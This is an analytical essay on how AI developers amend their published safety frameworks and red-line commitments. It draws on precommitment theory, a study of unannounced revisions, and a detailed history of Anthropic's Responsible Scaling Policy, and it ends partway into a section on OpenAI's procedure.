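# Amendment rules for AI developers' red lines: how to make safety commitments harder to weaken, and whether it helps

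## Red lines, safety frameworks and the problem of later revision

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test those models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover AI systems that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with major cyberattacks, escape human control, or take over AI research. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and the evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

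Each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The law lists topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

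An amendment rule is the procedure a developer must follow to change its framework, and it is usually short. About half of the frameworks METR collected name nobody who must approve or review a change. The rest name only people or bodies within the company, such as a board, an executive committee or a senior officer.

### If-then commitments and red lines

Many of the promises in these documents are conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does.

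Karnofsky works through one if-then commitment in detail. It applies if a model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, who would have a "substantial" chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither deploy nor keep the model until it can.

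Such a commitment has an effect only after someone has judged whether a model's abilities could enable extreme harm, and whether safeguards have made it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats these as separate thresholds. The developer usually makes both judgments.

A red line is a commitment not to train, deploy or use an AI system in a stated way, or not to do so until stated safeguards are in place. The delay in Karnofsky's example is a red line, but a promise to run tests every six months is not. Some writers use the phrase for the dangerous capability instead. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, for example, describes a commitment that takes effect when "red-line capabilities" are discovered. Drafters should consider both the commitment and the capability threshold, because a company can weaken its protection as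 easily by raising the threshold as by softening the commitment.

The broadest red line so far came from the AI Seoul Summit. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. METR made that count before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

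### The calm year and the costly year

Suppose a developer adopts Karnofsky's example when its best model is nowhere near the threshold. At that point, the promise requires some testing and planning. According to Karnofsky's primer, one attraction of this kind of commitment is that people who think the capability is imminent and people who think it may never arrive can accept the same text.

Two years later, the developer has a finished model that its testers cannot clear, and the safeguards need another eight months. Two rivals are about to release models of similar strength. Keeping the promise would now cost the company most of a year's revenue from the new model, and it might also lose its place at the frontier. The executives and directors who answer for those losses also have the authority to amend the framework, so they can meet and replace the promise instead of breaking it.

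Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when its makers will want to depart from it when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even to a far-sighted policymaker whose goals never change. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the government does best to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so unless a law forbids building, they build and the government pays for the protection.

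Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the citizens' decisions, and S social welfare. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed. The best plan made in advance also accounts for how expecting π₂ affects x₁, which adds the term (∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]. Unless that term is zero, choosing the policy that looks best in each period gives a worse result overall.

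For an AI developer, x₁ includes the work that people do before the dangerous model exists. Engineers have a strong reason to finish the safeguards early if they believe the company will keep its promise to delay, and less reason if they expect it to rewrite the promise. When they expect a rewrite, the model arrives before the safeguards are ready, and the delay then looks unreasonable.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the rewrite he led at Anthropic. He says the old framework led the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) than it otherwise would have. He thinks this never required an ironclad promise, because much of the pressure comes from the embarrassment of missing a public target. He saw the urgency disappear when the next targets looked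 unattainable, as with protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky has a stake in defending the rewrite, which he had sought for about a year. Still, his account is some evidence that a promise can have an effect even if its maker can revise it.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a different problem, which is that preferences change. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes wanting to thwart his own later wishes. Knowing he will want to watch the late movie, he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. This is a precommitment, an act that removes a later choice or makes it harder. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, sets out the traditional view that precommitment is a calm decision that prevents later impulsive ones.

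The standard image of self-binding is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Many writers have described constitutions in the same way, as a people's protection against its own predictable lapses. The philosopher Jon Elster did much to spread the image, but he qualified it in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He writes that in politics people mostly bind others, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Similarly, a safety framework adopted by a company's current directors binds their successors and the managers under them, and it mostly protects outsiders. Directors who release themselves from a red line therefore put mostly other people at risk, whereas Ulysses would have risked himself by releasing his crew from their promise.

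### Who is fit to say that a red line was a mistake

The analogy with Ulysses fails at one important point, because he learns nothing from the song that should change his mind, whereas a developer may learn a great deal in two years. The test behind the threshold may turn out to measure memorised answers, or a cheaper safeguard may work better than the one named in the framework. Karnofsky warned in a 2024 primer that the evaluations and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived within a year or two. The developer therefore has better information when it revises a commitment than when it made it, but worse incentives. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Safety frameworks raise the same question about the earlier and later developer, and it has no general answer.

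Pressure makes it harder, because it affects what people believe as well as what they want. Under Anthropic's old framework, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The same pressure affects judgments about whether a red line was badly drawn. Capable people look much harder for flaws in a rule once it becomes a serious burden, and they will usually find some, since every rule has them.

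Ambiguous evidence makes it easier for this bias to affect decisions. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that a risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after one randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this inconclusive, a person can sincerely argue for keeping the red line or for moving it.

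The people who set red lines in a calm year still aren't impartial. Schelling concedes that he writes about people who refuse to get out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that prefers bed has no advocate. Similarly, the drafters of a framework get the goodwill when they make a promise, but others have to keep it. This is a reason to suspect that some red lines were too ambitious from the start. Karnofsky wants revision to be difficult only when a company has a bad reason for abandoning a good policy. Few people would disagree, but no one can write a procedure that detects motives. Amendment rules consist mostly of crude substitutes for good judgment, such as involving people who lose nothing from a delay, imposing a waiting period, and requiring developers to explain changes publicly.

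### Formal and informal entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. The classic examples are constitutional rules, which the summary of Holmes (1988), *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, describes as "deliberately structured so as to be difficult to change". Holmes addresses the objection that a text ratified two centuries ago should not have such power over people alive today. A company owes its successors less than a democracy owes its citizens, but the worry about outdated rules applies to companies too.

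Formal entrenchment works through votes, delays and consents. Schelling's earlier paper *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows how such devices work and where they fail. In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house. He can act as agent for a board that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, or he can bet a third party $5,000 that he will not go higher. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. In Schelling's terms, the device moves the negotiation to a different person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. Requiring someone's consent to change a framework does the same, so a trustee whom the chief executive can easily persuade adds little protection.

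Informal entrenchment works through reputation and habit. Schelling treats pledging one's reputation as a powerful commitment, and sometimes the only one available. But it works only if the audience can see both the original position and the final outcome, because a change that nobody notices does not damage a reputation.

Anthropic's experience suggests that informal constraints on revision, such as reputation, can be stronger than formal ones, but can also protect a promise that the policy does not quite contain. Its written rule, in the version METR quotes, called for a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of financially disinterested trustees), and approval by the board. Karnofsky complains instead that observers treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any less binding revision as dishonourable.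 Yet the old text contained a clause that let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund observe that many people took the pause commitment to be firmer than it was, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

### Five ways a commitment stops binding

Amendment is only one way out. The developer with the unfinished safeguards has at least five.

| Route | What the developer does | Reach of the amendment rule |
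|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Replaces the promise to delay with a promise to publish a risk assessment | Direct |
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the text and decides that the chance of success is not "substantial" | None, unless the rule treats a new reading as a change |
| Escape clause | Declares that a careless rival is close to a stronger model, so the commitment no longer applies | Covers the clause's wording, not its use |
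| Plain breach | Deploys the model without the safeguards | None |
| Transfer | Hands the model to a joint venture that has promised nothing | None, unless the commitment follows the model |

Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to see because the text doesn't change. Karnofsky reports that staff at Anthropic disagreed about whether its "ASL-3" security standard required stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Choosing the easier reading of such a standard loosens it, even if nobody votes on the change. The baseline for measuring risk can also shift. Some developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, so each release makes the next one look like a small addition. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such moving baselines may permit "risk creep", in which the level of risk rises gradually.

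A developer that honestly invokes an escape clause doesn't break its commitment, because the clause is part of the commitment. The model wording that METR offered in 2023, which Karnofsky reproduces, would have the developer tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. A clause without such conditions gives the developer something close to an unwritten power to amend its commitment.

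Legal duties change which of these exits is most attractive. Under the California law a developer must comply with its published framework, so plain breach may be unlawful, while a material change requires only publication and a justification. A well-advised company that wants to escape a red line will therefore amend it first, which makes the amendment rule more important than it was when the whole framework was voluntary. But if a drafter makes amendment very hard and leaves the definitions loose, developers will try to escape through the definitions instead. How often developers take the other four exits is an empirical question, but a drafter should at least close the obvious ones by defining the key terms, saying who interprets them, and stating which affiliates and partners the commitment covers.

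### The order of a drafter's choices

The drafter first needs to decide which commitments to protect, because a rule that makes the whole framework hard to change will also freeze test procedures that ought to change every few months. The drafter can then decide whose consent a change needs and by what majority, how long the company must wait between announcing a change and applying it, and who outside the company reviews the proposal during that wait. Once these obstacles are identified, it is easier to decide whether loosening a commitment should face more of them than tightening it. Expiry dates and escape clauses follow, since they determine when a commitment can lapse without an amendment.

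The remaining question is where to put the commitment. It could be written into a policy, a corporate charter or a contract with someone who can enforce it, or it could rest on public expectations alone. A poor choice can undo all the earlier work. For example, a two-thirds requirement written into a policy protects very little if a bare majority of the same board can repeal the whole policy, including the requirement.

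## What past revisions changed, and how visibly

Seven AI developers have issued more than one version of their safety framework, which provides some evidence of how companies use the power to amend. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions from twelve developers, followed each commitment from one version to the next, and checked whether the developer had told readers about the changes. The study covers twelve revisions and 710 instances of a commitment. The other five developers had published only one labelled version, so they contribute nothing to the count.

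### How much a reader can learn from the developer

Zhu counts any sentence that binds a developer to a practice as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, which might be a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy. A change is announced if someone reading only that account would know which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the reader would learn what kind of commitment changed but not how. For example, Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it switched from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve. A change is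 silent if the account gives no sign of it. If a revision has M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the strict silent revision rate is (S + P) / M and the lenient rate is S / M.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what changed. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30 percent, and the strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent. Some developers were frank about large changes. Meta recorded in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But in April 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, keeping only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. It did not mention this in any of the twelve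 items in its changelog.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Governance commitments changed more often than any other type, and 78 percent of those changes were silent on the same measure. An amendment rule is a governance commitment, so a drafter should expect developers to revise it too.

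Some changes come without a new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file with one that had the same label but lacked the wording that brought models merely matching the frontier into scope.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Anthropic's rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026 and Meta's of April 2026 account for 246 of the 392 changes, so the silent rates mostly describe these two companies. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that loosen a commitment falls from 75 to 67 percent. The silent rates exclude xAI, the developer that told readers least. It made 88 material changes over four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu had nothing to compare them with.

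The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them Meta's. If those are included, just under half of all material changes weakened a commitment. Around fifty of the weakened commitments also became stricter in some respect, but Zhu classifies these mixed changes as weakenings. The count also gives every material change the same weight, whether it moves a review date or removes a promise to pause.

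The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain than the overall rates. On the lenient measure it almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a change whether they weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to explain what had happened to the commitment when they weakened it. Only 54 strengthenings came with an account, and the significance test overstates its precision because it treats changes within one revision as independent.

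Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding. The only human who reviewed the results was Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote the policy behind 42 percent of the changes, though nothing suggests this biased the results. In a sample of fifty commitments, two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about which ones the developer had announced. Their agreement scores on announcements were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

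When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. A drafter can reasonably rely on the finding that readers cannot fully identify most changes from the developer's account, but the 30 percent figure is a rough estimate. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI developers account for their changes less fully than companies in other regulated industries.

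### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Two of the companies revised their frameworks during the scoring, so the researchers could see what had changed.

In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may also provide" vetted outside testers or government agencies with unredacted copies of its publications. Its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations became "may notify". These changes lowered xAI's scores on outside verification and on escalation. Zhu counts 17 commitments loosened in the revision, but also 10 strengthened and 7 added. xAI did not explain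 these changes, nor did it explain why it replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty rate with a qualitative test in June 2026.

Google DeepMind loosened its framework in September 2025 through small edits. It had promised that the argument for a model's safety "will be updated" through further testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". One danger threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version still referred to substantial acceleration but omitted the number and dates, though the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Its next revision,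 in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and loosened six.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a weaker text need not mean weaker practice. A company might improve its internal process while simplifying the public description of it, or do the reverse. Some original commitments may also have been badly calibrated, in which case the revision reflects learning. The caution is fair, but a weaker text can still reduce accountability, because outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so deleting a promise can also remove something the state could have enforced.

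### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy has the longest and best-documented history, with nine versions in under three years. In September 2023 the company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the required safeguards.

The October 2024 version softened this. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu codes the change as silent. In its changelog, Anthropic even described the new version as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That description had some basis, because the policy in force in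 2025 still contained a narrower promise to pause training in certain cases until the security standard was in place.

The same revision widened the escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

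Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy on a page that also lists four ways it fell short of the letter of the first version. In one case it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the decision and the company's reason, which was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The summary of the same revision on Anthropic's website describes the additions but omits this change, so even a careful reader who relied on the summary could miss it.

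On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections against model-weight theft that it would require for more dangerous models. The standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised ones, whereas the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

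Anthropic argued that the standard didn't need to cover these insiders. The standard was based on a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people gain access to an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause that than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but the company adopted it just before the stricter wording would have become expensive to meet.

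Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and removed the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the industry. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves used to be a company commitment and is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their protections.

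Two weeks before this rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier research-automation threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had contained the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this requirement. However, Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risks from its newest model, and the new policy requires a broader Risk Report every three to six months. These reports preserve part of the work, but the company no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

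Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 as evidence that companies can explain their revisions, and Anthropic did publish an extensive account of its reasoning, about 14,000 words by Zhu's count. Yet 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure, and 27 on the lenient one. In its account, Anthropic defended the removal of the pause at length but did not mention, for instance, that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

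Four smaller revisions followed:

- **April 2, 2026 (3.1).** Anthropic clarified that its research-automation threshold concerned a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also stated that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it.
- **April 29 (3.2).** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
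- **May 26 (3.3).** Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and its rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
- **July 8 (3.4).** The company decided that the research-automation threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making it much faster than it would otherwise be. It also began to require that at least 200 employees see the fully unredacted Risk Reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance had done so, and promised to disclose that redactions exist.

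Anthropic called the April 2 changes mostly clarifications. Zhu traced that revision separately and found five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one was an addition. The April 29 revision clearly tightened the policy.

Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest when it was updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), but the company's conduct had already changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the research-automation threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

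Management chose this pause and could end it without an amendment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) describes recent voluntary steps by the company as ones "we hope to formalize over time". He still considers pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable.

### The argument over the pause commitment

Anthropic removed the commitment mainly because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also concluded that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the kind of safety argument a developer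 should be able to make.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to support it on balance. They consider three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer something else. They note that Anthropic left its existing protections in place and that its Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

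Williams and Freund set out several objections to the change. The old promise gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to deploy a dangerous model, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would also have shown everyone that a leading developer took the danger seriously. Admitting to high risk in a report and then justifying deployment is unlikely to have that effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may loosen theirs too without adopting the reports. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have kept some less demanding promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. And if collective action is the problem, they argue, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

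The defenders are right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worth little. But their three options omit a fourth, which was to keep the pause and make the escape clause harder to use, for instance by requiring public evidence about the competitor. Their point about existing protections is also weaker than it sounds, since Anthropic had narrowed the security standard nine months earlier. Its November decision to hold back models suggests that acting alone is sometimes practical, though delaying general release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development.

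### Correcting an error, adapting to rivals, or escaping a cost

An ideal amendment rule would let a developer correct mistakes quickly, require it to prove any claim about rivals, and stop it from dropping a commitment merely because keeping it had become expensive. Applying such a rule means telling these cases apart. The table is an attempt to do this for some of the better documented changes.

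| Change | Stated reason | Most likely explanation | Cause for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Correction of an error | It had just missed a deadline |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Theft by staff adds little to the relevant risks | Correction or relief from a cost | It was about to apply the standard for the first time |
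| xAI drops its commitment to outside testing of safeguards (August 2025) | None | Unknown | It published no account |
| Microsoft discusses improvements every twelve months instead of six (February 2026) | Alignment with regulation | Relief from a cost | The longer interval may allow better reviews |
| Anthropic drops its general pause commitment (February 2026) | A lone pause would let careless rivals set the pace | Adaptation to rivals | It says this situation has not arisen |
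| Anthropic rewords its research-automation threshold (April and July 2026) | The wording did not capture the intended danger | Correction of an error | Both changes excluded cases that some readers would have counted |

Adaptation to rivals is the easiest of these to recognise, because developers have little reason to hide it. OpenAI, for instance, stated in its 2025 changelog that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. Outsiders can also check part of the claim against rivals' releases and published safeguards. A prediction that a competitor will behave badly later is harder to check.

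Developers never say they changed a rule because it was burdensome, so outsiders have to infer that motive from the timing of the change and from evidence that the company was struggling to comply. This evidence is inconclusive, because developers often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it. Anthropic's longer testing interval, for example, may have both improved its tests and made its deadlines easier to meet.

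Anthropic announced that it had crossed its research-automation threshold four months after rewording it, which counts against the suspicion that it reworded the threshold simply to avoid crossing it. But by then crossing the threshold required much less of the company, since the policy now called mainly for security projects, internal monitoring and reviewed reports.

The overall pattern is also inconclusive. Three-quarters of changes to existing commitments loosened them, which looks suspicious because honest corrections should sometimes tighten a commitment. But the same pattern would appear if the first drafters had promised too much, as Karnofsky believes they did at Anthropic. An outsider would need the test results, cost estimates and board papers from the time of the decision to tell which explanation is right, and developers rarely publish those.

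A drafter therefore shouldn't make the procedure depend on the developer's motive. Outsiders can usually tell whether a change loosens a commitment and whether the company is about to release a model that the old wording would have constrained. An amendment rule based on those two facts would have applied to the May 2025 change whether or not Anthropic was right about insiders.

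## The amendment rules developers have adopted

The amendment clauses in published safety frameworks set the same steps whether a company is loosening a commitment or tightening it, and whether or not it is about to release a model. Most clauses are a sentence or two about who approves a new version. Anthropic's is one of the most detailed, so it is a good example of what these rules require and what they leave open.

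### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's amendment rule is the last item in the governance section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The only other requirements are that Anthropic publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", record the differences in a changelog and keep the current text on its website.

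At Anthropic, only management can formally propose an amendment. A board that wants a change can presumably tell the chief executive to propose one, but the trustees can only ask. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy from day to day, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An officer who finds a commitment awkward can therefore reinterpret it instead of proposing an amendment, which would need a board vote. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not substance, so it might well miss a strained interpretation.

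The clause doesn't specify what share of the board's votes is needed for approval, so the company's ordinary voting rules presumably apply. Board approval hasn't been slow either. Anthropic followed version 3.0 with four amended versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, or one every 34 days on average.

### Consultation and consent

In the terms used for amendment rules, a veto holder is someone who must consent before a change can take effect. An adviser is someone the company has to consult about the change, though it does not have to follow their view.

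Anthropic's policy gives its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) both advisory and approval roles. When choosing outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, the company promises to "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT". The trustees therefore have a veto and the directors advise, whereas for amendments the roles are reversed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Risk Reports themselves. But the board and the Trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

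The trustees can refuse to approve a report that excuses a high level of risk by pointing to competitors. But the requirement to get their approval is part of the policy, so the board could delete it after consulting them, even if they objected. A drafter who gives someone a veto over a decision should also give that person a veto over changes to the provision that grants it.

Consultation still has some value. Trustees who see a draft early may spot a problem, and directors who overrule them have to do it knowingly. The Trust also chooses most of Anthropic's directors, which gives the board a reason to listen. But how much consultation helps depends on details the clause leaves out. It doesn't specify when the trustees must receive the draft or how long they have to consider it, so a phone call on the morning of the vote would arguably be enough. It also doesn't specify whether anyone must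 disclose the trustees' objections.

The policy is much more precise about Risk Reports. Anthropic must send a Risk Report to its outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and must ask for public comments within 30 days. The policy has no similar requirements for amendments. None of the changelog entries records what the trustees thought of a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether they welcomed the removal of the pause commitment, opposed it or were divided.

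### Same-day publication and notice

Publication lets people find out what a company has changed, while advance notice also gives them a chance to object before the change takes effect, when an objection might still make a difference. Anthropic's clause requires publication but not advance notice, so the company can comply by publishing a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The public therefore couldn't read the argument for dropping the general pause commitment until the commitment had been dropped.

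Anthropic does give its customers notice of rule changes. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company published new rules for using its models on October 8 and put them into effect 35 days later, on November 12. The notice makes commercial sense because customers may have to change their products to comply. A safety framework binds Anthropic itself, so outsiders don't have to prepare in the same way. But they bear much of the risk if the company loosens a safeguard, and they have no guaranteed time to respond.

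Anthropic publicly posted one related document, a new policy on reporting noncompliance, on March 24, 2026, after releasing it to its staff in February.

Anthropic records changes to its policy better than it gives notice of them. Its website has marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4. The obvious gap is version 3.0, for which the changelog has only two sentences and a link to an explanation. Because that version was a complete rewrite, a table matching old commitments to new ones would be easier to read than a marked-up copy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on policy changes since the previous report. It covers the revised thresholds for research automation and for novel weapons, as well as the new rules on redactions.

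### Commitments outside the clause

The amendment clause covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic now keeps many of its more concrete plans in other documents. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the policy names nobody who must approve changes to them. The company promises to try not to lower goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is the policy's closest equivalent to a rule against self-serving revision, but it depends on the company's motive, and nobody is assigned to judge whether the company has kept to it.

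Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed or substantially changed, so anyone can compare the results with the original goals. For example, in February 2026 the company set a goal for finding jailbreaks, with a target date of January 1, 2027, and removed it that October after completing it early.

The safeguards described in Risk Reports are even easier to change. Anthropic must either follow these descriptions or report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later Risk Report, so it can change a safeguard first and disclose the change months later. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

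This arrangement makes sense for safeguards that engineers need to adjust often. But a developer can make a red line easier to change by moving it out of the policy and into one of these documents. The board would have to approve the move, but not later changes to the red line. The commitments in Amodei's November essay, such as Anthropic's promise to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, have even less protection because no amendment rule covers them.

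Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, but the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Senate Bill 53 and other regulatory requirements, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). Someone checking whether a regulator could enforce a particular red line therefore needs to look at both documents.

### OpenAI's procedure

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and recommends safeguards. Company leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

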